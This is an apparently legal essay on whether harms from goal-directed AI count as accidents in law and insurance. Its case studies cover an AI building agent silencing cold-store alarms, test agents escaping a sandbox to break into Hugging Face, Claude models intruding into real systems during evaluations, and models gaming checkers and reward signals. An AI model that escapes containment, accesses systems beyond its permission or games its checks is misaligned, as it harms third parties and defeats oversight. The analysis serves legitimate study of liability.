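# Whether harms from goal-directed AI systems count as accidents in law and insurance

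## What does "accident" mean when a machine was pursuing a goal?

A goal-directed AI system chooses actions for their effect on some target and adapts when something obstructs it. Such a system may do damage on the way to its target even though nobody wanted the damage and the system worked exactly as its training had shaped it to work. Whether that damage is an accident matters in practice because the word, or a similar idea, helps determine who can recover money, from whom, and whether an insurer has to pay. A burst pipe doesn't raise this difficulty because it has no goal. A burglar does have a goal, but a burglar is a person, and courts have long practice in deciding what a person intended.

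### How a system comes to have a goal

Developers of modern AI systems usually train a system rather than write a goal into its software. They build a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and choose a rule for scoring its behaviour. Training repeatedly adjusts the values so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the system's actions. The goal that the trained system actually pursues is called its learned objective.

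A system can learn a different objective from the one its developer specified, because the score only covers its behaviour in training. Two versions of a network can score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that which version the developer gets depends partly on chance, such as the random values from which training began.

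"Goal" in this usage describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. So a witness who testifies that an agent "was trying to save electricity" has described a pattern in its conduct, but has not established whether anything inside the machine legally counts as intent.

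Harm can come about by three routes.

The developer may choose a harmful target, meaning one that does damage when the system pursues it effectively. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the usual mechanism, goal misspecification, in which the system pursues a training objective that leaves out something people care about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a small-scale example. In text adaptations of simple grid puzzles, leading language models collected high visible rewards while doing badly on safety aims that the reward did not include. Further reinforcement learning did not correct the failure, since it still trained the models on an incomplete target.

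The developer may instead specify the right target, but training may produce a different one, a mislearned target. The standard example is a video-game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level went together with collecting the coin, so the agent learned to head for the end, and it kept doing so when that no longer earned the reward. Shah and colleagues describe a stranger example, in which an agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering skilfully round obstacles while its score fell further below zero. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Getting stuck looks like an ordinary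 breakdown, but the agent that competently followed the wrong partner scored worse, since an agent that stands still or wanders at random usually scores about zero.

The last route is harmful means, where the system takes harmful steps to reach a legitimate target. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a sales agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and its inbox held too few genuine sales to make up the difference. It could meet the quota by logging invalid sales, such as claiming a colleague's sale as its own. In another, an agent had to complete a batch of tasks, one of which came as an empty file. One model read the checking program, found that it tested only the format of the answers, and wrote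 a summary of an article that did not exist.

Every leading model in the study, most of them released in 2025, sometimes did something of this kind in most of the settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning did it 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw substantially reduced the behaviour but did not end it. The study defines the behaviour as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly, and this combination makes it hard to say whether any resulting harm is an accident.

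### The cold store

The facts of an invented case are easier to change than those of a real one, such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Suppose a developer, Corvane, trains an agent to run commercial buildings. Millgate Properties deploys it in one of its buildings and tells it to cut energy costs. One of the tenants, Ashby Medical, keeps medicines in a cold store on the ground floor. The agent switches the cold store off at night and silences the alarms that would have brought someone to switch it back on. Ashby loses medicines worth $2 million. Nobody at any of the three companies wanted this loss or told the agent to touch the alarms.

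As described, this is a case of harmful means, since there is nothing wrong with wanting a lower electricity bill. Small changes in how Corvane trained the agent would change that classification. If Corvane had scored the agent only on the size of the bill, the target itself would be the problem. Suppose instead that Corvane had correctly penalised the agent whenever a store grew warm, but that a warm store in the training buildings always set off an alarm, which the agent could not switch off. The agent might then have learned to avoid alarms, a mislearned target that would cause no trouble until the agent reached a building where it could silence the alarms. Ashby's staff would find the same warm room in all three versions, and the differences would be in Corvane's training records.

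Throughout, the agent switched off the power and silenced the alarms to meet its target, and the spoiled medicines were a by-product that did not serve that target. Much of the legal disagreement is about whether a court looks at the steps, which were purposeful, or at the result, which was not.

### Three bodies of rules

Tort law allows a person who has suffered a wrong to claim compensation from whoever is responsible for it. Its main form is negligence, which is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm. Ashby would argue that a careful landlord limits software's control over a tenant's refrigeration, and that a careful developer tests for disabled alarms. Ashby would not have to show that the loss was likely. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), the House of Lords held a council liable for leaving a derelict boat where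 children could reach it, because the injury that followed was foreseeable, though not particularly probable. Tort law also includes some strict liability, where the claimant need not prove carelessness, and vicarious liability, where one party, typically an employer, answers for the wrongs of another. Pleading that nobody wanted the harm does little for a defendant in negligence, because that is true of most negligence claims.

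Product liability gives the injured person a claim against those who make or sell a defective product. The court examines the condition of the product rather than people's conduct. For an AI system, the defect would usually be in the design, meaning that the product is unreasonably dangerous or less safe than people are entitled to expect. Ashby would argue that a building agent that can silence a safety alarm to save electricity has such a defect. Good intentions would not be a defence for Corvane, and in many legal systems neither would carefulness, although the tests for a design defect often involve questions of reasonable care.

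Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people. The standard American business policy, the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, covers liability for bodily injury and property damage. The insurer has a duty to defend (to pay for the lawyers) and a duty to indemnify (to pay the judgment or settlement). Both duties depend on an "occurrence", which the policy usually defines as an accident. So in insurance, unlike in negligence or product liability, "accident" is a contract term whose meaning the parties can litigate, under tests that vary from court to court. The underlying principle, called fortuity, is that insurance covers chance losses, not losses that the policyholder intended or knew would happen. Carelessness does not by itself defeat fortuity. Most businesses that are sued are sued for carelessness, so a liability policy that excluded it would be close to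 worthless.

### Three senses of one word

People who disagree about whether something was an accident often agree about the facts and mean different things by the word.

When people call something an accident, they sometimes mean that nobody intended the result. A driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist has had an accident in this sense, and may still go to prison for it. Sometimes they mean that nobody was at fault, which is usually the meaning of "it was just an accident". The driver's crash was not an accident in this sense, because the driver was at fault. And sometimes they mean an unexpected event that happened at a particular time and place. A bridge that rusts for thirty years in plain view has not had an accident in this third sense, even though nobody intended the rust.

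Whether the cold store loss was an accident depends on which meaning is used. No person intended the medicines to spoil. Whether anyone was at fault is undecided, and depends on what Corvane tested and what limits Millgate set. Whether the loss was unexpected may differ between the parties. It surprised Ashby's staff, who opened a door one morning and found the medicines spoiled. Corvane's engineers could hardly claim the same surprise if they had watched earlier versions of the agent disable alarms in testing.

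### Whose accident?

*Board of Management of Trim Joint District School v Kelly* (1914) clearly illustrates that dependence on standpoint. The House of Lords had to decide whether a schoolmaster had died by accident when his pupils killed him on purpose.

*Legal "Accidents"*, a 1928 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, describes the killing of Kelly, an assistant master at an industrial school in Trim, Ireland. Kelly had stopped the boys playing hurley in the school yard and had caught one of them stealing. The boys armed themselves with hurley sticks, brooms and "scrubs" (heavy blocks of wood on broom handles), hid in a shed, and rushed out and struck him on the head as he came past. A criminal court found two of them guilty of manslaughter. Kelly's mother claimed compensation from the school board under the Workmen's Compensation Act 1906, which covered injury by accident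 in the course of employment and did not require her to prove that the employer was to blame.

The Lords had the case argued twice and then split four to three in favour of the mother, who kept her £100. *Accidental Murder*, a New Zealand newspaper report from June 1914, reports that the majority counted any injury the employee had neither expected nor designed as an accident under the Act. Earl Loreburn asked whether a railway guard would lose his compensation because someone had wrecked the train by laying a log across the line. He said the wrecking was deliberate, but it was still an accident from the standpoint of the guard's employment. Lord Dunedin, dissenting, took accident to be the opposite of design and thought that a man whom others had plotted to attack could not have met with one.

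The 1928 article also recounts an earlier case that is closer to the cold store case. A boy on a railway bridge dropped a stone, hoping to get it down the funnel of an express engine. It broke the cab window instead, and a splinter entered the eye of the driver, who died some months later. The first judge refused the widow compensation because the boy had dropped the stone wilfully. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that the injury was an accident from the driver's point of view, even though the boy had dropped the stone deliberately. The boy was aiming for the funnel and did not intend to hurt the driver. Trim went further, because the attackers there intended the injury. If even an intended injury can be an accident to its victim, Ashby's loss can be one too, at least under a statute that is applied from the victim's point of view.

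Few statutes do so as openly as the Act of 1906, and an insurance policy is a different kind of document. The English Court of Appeal considered one in *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), where a nightclub doorman had punched a man and badly injured him. The doorman's employer, a security company, was insured against liability for "accidental bodily injury". The trial judge said the core issue was whose perspective to take. The punch was no accident to the doorman, who meant to do serious harm, but both sides agreed that it was one to the victim and to the company. The judge chose the company's perspective because it was the policyholder, and the Court of Appeal agreed. It reasoned that vicarious liability can make an employer answer for what an employee did, but does not attribute the employee's state of mind to the employer. The judges doubted that *Trim* was a safe guide to an insurance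 contract, and added that the result could well have been different if the company's board had adopted a deliberately aggressive policy towards troublesome customers.

A court that took the same approach to similar wording in Millgate's policy would ask what Millgate's directors foresaw. The agent's persistence with the alarms would not count against them merely because it was purposeful. The comparison is imperfect, because the court relied on the fact that the security company had bought cover for precisely the risk that doormen create. Millgate may have bought its policy before anyone there had thought about AI agents.

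### The same argument among AI researchers

AI safety researchers have also argued over the word "accident", mostly without referring to these cases. They commonly divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where people use a system to do harm, and accidents, where harm occurs against people's wishes.

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that the most likely disasters fit neither category ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because competition rewards them for it. On this view, calling the outcome an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, so the dichotomy leaves out negligence, which lies between the two.

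Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied to Krueger's post that people who call a harm from a company's product an "accident" still tend to blame the company. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Krueger's preferred term, "structural" risk, sounded to Shah much more like a way of saying that no particular person or firm had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that it would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives discourage care. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, added everyday examples, such as a driver who shuts their eyes for a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. Byrnes also noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame.

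Shah and Byrnes seem to have the stronger case on usage. They use "accident" for harm that nobody intended, while Krueger takes the word to imply that nobody was at fault, and ordinary English permits both. But Krueger later clarified that the main target was the two-way division, and Byrnes agreed on that point. Krueger also remarked, "A known side-effect is not an accident," which does not depend on usage in the same way. An insurer could say the same about a policyholder who knew what would happen, and in most courts that would be a respectable argument.

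The forum post *Proposal* makes the opposite recommendation. It urges people to describe the danger from AI with the wrong goals as accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident with heavy machinery, because the public understands such accidents and expects safety rules for them. One commenter objected that there may be an accident when people build the AI, but what follows is the work of an agent with its own aims, which seemed to the commenter more like war. The cold store case is far from war, but the objection identifies what the machinery comparison leaves out, since ordinary machines don't silence alarms that get in the way of a goal.

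In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment (AI systems doing harm of their own accord). Once AI systems are agents, Ngo says, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something, and after that the two cases look much alike. This may be good advice for engineers, who need similar monitoring for both, but it is less useful to a court, which has to know who gave the instruction before it can decide who should pay.

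Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, asks instead whose values a bad outcome expresses. Grace imagines Bob, a businessman whose firm will thrive if he buys an AI system to plan its strategy and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually devote all the world's resources to propping up businesses like Bob's. This looks like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, but also like misalignment because it satisfies the machines' values. It may also have been an accident on the part of the legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob. Because the outcome required both Bob's choice and the systems' objective, Grace doubts that it makes sense to trace it to one party's values alone.

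Millgate's position is a milder version of Bob's. The same actions that ruined Ashby's stock gave Millgate the cheaper electricity it wanted, at least for a while. Unlike Millgate, though, Bob had some idea of where things were heading. If Millgate's managers had seen the agent silence an alarm in another building and left it running, their lawyers could still say that nobody wanted the medicines to spoil, but not that nobody foresaw it.

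## If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, did anyone intend it?

Nobody wanted the medicines in the cold store to spoil, and the agent gained nothing when they did. A break-in is harder to call unintended, because people do not usually get into someone else's computers and copy files by mistake. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers and copied files, although no one at OpenAI had told them to. Whether the law can find intent in these events affects which claims Hugging Face could bring and whether anyone committed a crime.

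### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. When it disclosed the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the most they could do. The models ran as agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the public internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

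On 8 July agents began getting out of the sandbox and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their exercises, and went there to get them. According to a fuller account of the damage that OpenAI published in August, agents ran their own commands between 11 and 13 July on 41 of the workers that process data in Hugging Face's live service. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private files belonging to CyberGym, another test of hacking ability. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

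It took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's systems to identify whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system, based on a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell which language model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up.

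OpenAI had received warnings, which matter to any argument about what it knew. In May, agents in other runs started passing messages to one another, which nobody had planned. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they had found and told the software's maker. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also wrote that the significance of the messages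 was not apparent at the time to the leaders in charge of incident response.

Like the cold store, this looks like a case of harmful means. The agents had a legitimate goal, solving a security exercise, but stealing the answers was not a legitimate way to reach it. But here the agents were trying to get what they took. OpenAI called its models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which is reasonable from its standpoint. From Hugging Face's standpoint, it was an attack, because strangers' software was in its systems collecting passwords over a weekend.

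### Three more victims

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the six to April. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the findings on 30 July.

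The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. These models therefore did not have to break out of the test environments to reach the internet.

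Three Claude models did the damage, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real. It carried on every time, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

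Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to go further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

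An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the episode closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and it found no run in which a model was pursuing a goal of its own. For a lawyer, the episode is useful because the people made much the same mistake each time, while the models' recorded reasoning differed.

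### Intent in tort

Under American tort law, a person intends a result if they act with the purpose of causing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. The usual illustration is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy in Washington State moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The state's Supreme Court held that the boy could be liable for battery, even if he had meant her no harm, provided he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

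Knowing that harm is likely is not enough to show intent. A firm that builds skyscrapers can be nearly sure that some worker will eventually get hurt, but it does not intend the injury. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, suggests limiting the substantial-certainty test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place. Without that limit, most large businesses would count as intentional wrongdoers under the test.

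Some torts against property require less. Courts have applied trespass to chattels, an old tort about meddling with other people's belongings, to computer intrusions. The defendant must have intended to meddle but need not have intended any damage, and a mistaken belief that they were entitled to meddle is generally no excuse. In California, the claimant must also show some harm to the computer or to the owner's use of it, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

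Nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI had the purpose of entering Hugging Face's systems. The argument for substantial certainty would start from 7 July, when the tests resumed. By then people at OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one internal system and that agents in earlier runs had reached the internet. That is good evidence that they knew another escape was possible, and perhaps that it was likely, but it falls well short of showing that they knew agents would enter another company's computers, let alone Hugging Face's. A claimant's lawyers would want to find out what else people at OpenAI had noticed, because its investigators later established that agents in unrelated runs had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May.

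OpenAI did intend its models to attack computers, only not these ones, but tort law would not transfer that intention to the attack on these. The law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so someone who throws a stone at one man and hits a bystander has committed battery on the bystander. But the doctrine requires a wrongful intention to begin with, and attacking your own test machines is not wrongful. Similarly, an archery club whose arrow leaves the range has not attacked the neighbours, though it has been careless, perhaps extremely careless.

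Anthropic has an easier defence on purpose and knowledge, because its staff thought the machines had no internet connection at all.

The answer depends mostly on whose state of mind a court examines. If the agents' own aims count, the break-in was intended. They entered Hugging Face's systems as a step towards the answers, and the law treats a person's chosen means as part of what they intend. Even Claude's mistaken beliefs about its surroundings would be little help as a defence to trespass, because someone who enters a neighbour's field honestly believing it is their own is still trespassing.

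### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, applies it to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Under the Act, it is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and either obtain information from it or recklessly cause damage. It is also an offence to knowingly transmit code and thereby intentionally cause damage. No court has yet decided how to apply these words when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

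Cohen and colleagues think the offence of recklessly causing damage is a plausible fit. OpenAI gave a highly capable model a hacking task, turned off its safeguards and left it some link to the outside, which a prosecutor could call disregarding a known risk. That may well be right, but the offence also requires that someone intentionally accessed the computer. If nobody at OpenAI intended the access, proving that people there were reckless about the damage is not enough.

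The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on have the same limitation. *United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell who in November 1988 released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Morris wanted it to spread quietly and use little of each machine's capacity. He misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and computers at universities and military sites across the country slowed down or crashed. On appeal Morris argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The court disagreed. In the statute as it then stood, "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the harm that followed. (Congress has since rewritten the provision, and the separate grades of intentional and reckless damage come from later versions.)

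*Morris* is strong authority that a program's independence does not protect the person who releases it. Morris did not choose the individual machines his program entered and could not call it back. But he wrote it to get into computers he had no permission to enter, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox because it wanted them to stay there.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update from Porsche had made his car's communications unit reboot repeatedly. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent under the Act, although no one at Porsche had wanted to break anything. The ruling came at an early stage, when a court takes the claimant's allegations as true, so it carries less weight than a judgment after trial. The case also differs from OpenAI's, because Porsche and Morris each reached the kind of computer they meant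 to reach and were wrong about the effect, while OpenAI was wrong about which computers its agents would reach.

A victim is unlikely to avoid this problem by alleging carelessness, because the Act expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Prosecutors may still test the Act's limits. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order can change which cases prosecutors bring, but they still have to prove the same elements of the offence.

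If the agents' states of mind counted, the Act would distinguish between cases that trespass law treats alike. On the usual reading, the intruder must know that the access is unauthorised. For most of each run, Claude reasoned as if the targets were part of an exercise that Anthropic had set. A human contractor who believed that would have a serious defence. Opus 4.7 would have lost much of that defence once it recognised that the company was real. OpenAI's agents would have had a weaker defence from the start, because they were working around restrictions to get onto the internet.

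### The suit in San Francisco

On 29 September 2026, the public interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Hugging Face had taken no legal action against OpenAI by then. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because the obvious plaintiff had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

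LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. That section applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". The last phrase makes section 502 a better fit than the federal Act, since OpenAI can cause access without gaining it itself, though it must still do so knowingly. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

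LASST was not hacked, and Section 502 gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. But the diversion must be a genuine response to the practice and not a way of manufacturing a lawsuit, and OpenAI could contest whether LASST's diversion meets that test.

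LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes the allegation as a failure by OpenAI to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) gives the alleged number as roughly 700.

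Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As evidence about the people involved, LASST points to the events of June and early July, especially the decision to resume testing two days after shutting down the compromised system. It also quotes the agents' written reasoning. Citing METR, LASST says some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". It says another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

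Actual knowledge looks difficult to prove for the reasons already given. Wilful blindness is a more promising allegation, but it is also hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. California courts need not use exactly that test for a state law. If they do, OpenAI's conduct after 5 July weakens LASST's case, because OpenAI investigated the compromise, closed the holes it found and notified the vendor. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue is harder for OpenAI to defend. But the staff had looked into the alert and seem to have misjudged it, and misjudging a danger is ordinarily negligence rather than wilful blindness.

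Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes LASST's more general position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". To support this, LASST cites a California statute, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute helps LASST on causation, but it does not obviously establish the knowledge that section 502 requires, because removing a defence does not prove an element of the claim.

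LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents that it develops or uses. Whitmer hopes this would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop such systems. It might, but the word "knowingly" raises the same difficulty again, because on OpenAI's account of what happened in July, no person there would have knowingly breached the order.

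An OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling on the claims had been reported by early December 2026. On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, brought a separate suit accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This is an accusation of carelessness, which does not depend on anyone having intended a break-in. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

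### Whose mind counts?

A company has no mind of its own, so courts must attribute someone else's state of mind to it. This is difficult even when only people are involved. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the June alert knew some things, and the people who resumed the tests in July may have known others. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind into an intention that no single employee had. An AI agent is another possible source of intent, and writers disagree about whether to consider it.

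The leading decision on the state of mind behind a computer program comes from Singapore. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), B2C2 used an automated program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange short of orders, and the exchange's software matched forced purchases by other customers with B2C2's fallback offers, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were based on a mistake and that B2C2 must be taken to have known about it.

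No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. The Court of Appeal held that when a deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input) makes a contract, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had set the extreme price for times when market data ran short. The majority did not accept that he had done so to exploit another trader's mistake, so Quoine lost on this point.

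If a court applied *Quoine* to the break-in, it would ask what OpenAI's researchers knew from the time they trained the model until the agents reached Hugging Face. This usefully examines real people, and the court would consider the warnings of May and June. But the Singapore court could look to the programmer's knowledge because the programmer had determined what the program would do. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to look for answers at Hugging Face. Training produced that behaviour, and a researcher can know everything about the training method without knowing that the behaviour will appear. A court applying the test to a trained system will therefore nearly always find that nobody intended the harm, and a developer that studied its models less would be even safer from a finding of intent. The trial judge in *Quoine* recognised that the law might have to develop differently for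 computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Lord Mance, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, which does not depend on what anyone actually knew.

A proposal published in July 2026 would instead attribute the AI's own intent to the company that runs it. A court following it would have to infer that intent from the AI's behaviour, much as Shah and colleagues infer a system's goal from what it does competently. The inference would be easy in the Hugging Face case, because the agents kept trying different ways in and took what they were looking for.

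American law already attributes employees' intentions to their employers in some cases. The Supreme Court held in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909) that a company can be guilty of a crime through an employee who acts within the job, and later courts have generally asked whether the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. If OpenAI had paid a human tester to complete the exercises, and the tester had broken into Hugging Face to do it, OpenAI could not have escaped liability simply by showing that its directors knew nothing. It seems odd that a company could improve its legal position by replacing the tester with software. The parallel isn't exact, though, because OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and stolen answers spoiled the measurement. An employee who steals the answers to the employer's own exam is not obviously working for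 the employer's benefit. English law is also more cautious, at least about insurance. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure*, the court declined to treat a nightclub doorman's state of mind as his employer's.

The best objection to attributing a model's state of mind to its developer comes from Anthropic's disclosure. In all three incidents, Anthropic's staff and its contractor wrongly believed that the machines were offline. If Claude's states of mind were Anthropic's, then Anthropic was a knowing intruder in the case of Opus 4.7, something like a wilfully blind one in the case of Mythos 5, and an honestly mistaken one in the case of the research model, until the model stopped. The company's guilt would depend on which model was running. That may be tolerable for deciding who pays for the clean-up, but it is a poor basis for punishment, which should depend on something a person did or decided. Also,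 much of the evidence of what these models "knew" is reasoning that they wrote down, and a developer that faced liability for that text might train its models to stop writing it.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as agents that have no intentions of their own but create risks for other people. They argue that the law should therefore hold the people and companies who design and use these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or else presume that they intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also argue that using a program instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. Under this approach, a court would ask whether a careful developer in OpenAI's position would have restarted the tests on 7 July, with the filters off, days after agents had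 taken over part of its network. The agents' written reasoning would still matter, because OpenAI could have monitored it.

An objective standard is the most workable of the three approaches for compensating victims, and it spares courts a debate about machine minds that they aren't equipped to settle. It works less well for wrongs that legislatures have defined by intention, because it cannot prove that someone "intentionally" accessed a computer. If courts presumed intention from foreseeability, they would make careless companies criminally liable without any legislature having decided to do so. If they didn't, no one would be guilty of a crime when an agent carried out an intrusion that would be criminal for a human hacker.

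Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. In 2019, the California Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses for income they lost because of a huge gas leak nearby. As far as either company has disclosed, the agents injured no one and destroyed no equipment, so Hugging Face's losses were mainly the cost of investigating, rebuilding systems and replacing credentials. The rule against recovering purely financial loss is less of an obstacle to intentional tort claims, which gives a victim a reason to keep alleging intent even when carelessness is much easier to prove. If a court did allow the negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that on 7 July a reasonable developer would have anticipated a break-in of this general kind.

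## When is harm from a learned objective foreseeable?

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, but not that anyone intended it. Foreseeability can be hard to prove when a learned objective caused the harm, because nobody wrote the objective down and the developer may discover it only when the system does something surprising.

Courts use foreseeability to help decide how much care a defendant should have taken and to limit the harms that a careless defendant has to pay for.

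### How much care was due

Almost any precaution is possible at some price, so a court needs a way to decide when the defendant has done enough. The best-known American method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour, and the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the size of the loss if it did, and the burden of taking precautions. Under the Hand formula, as lawyers call it, a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

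B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

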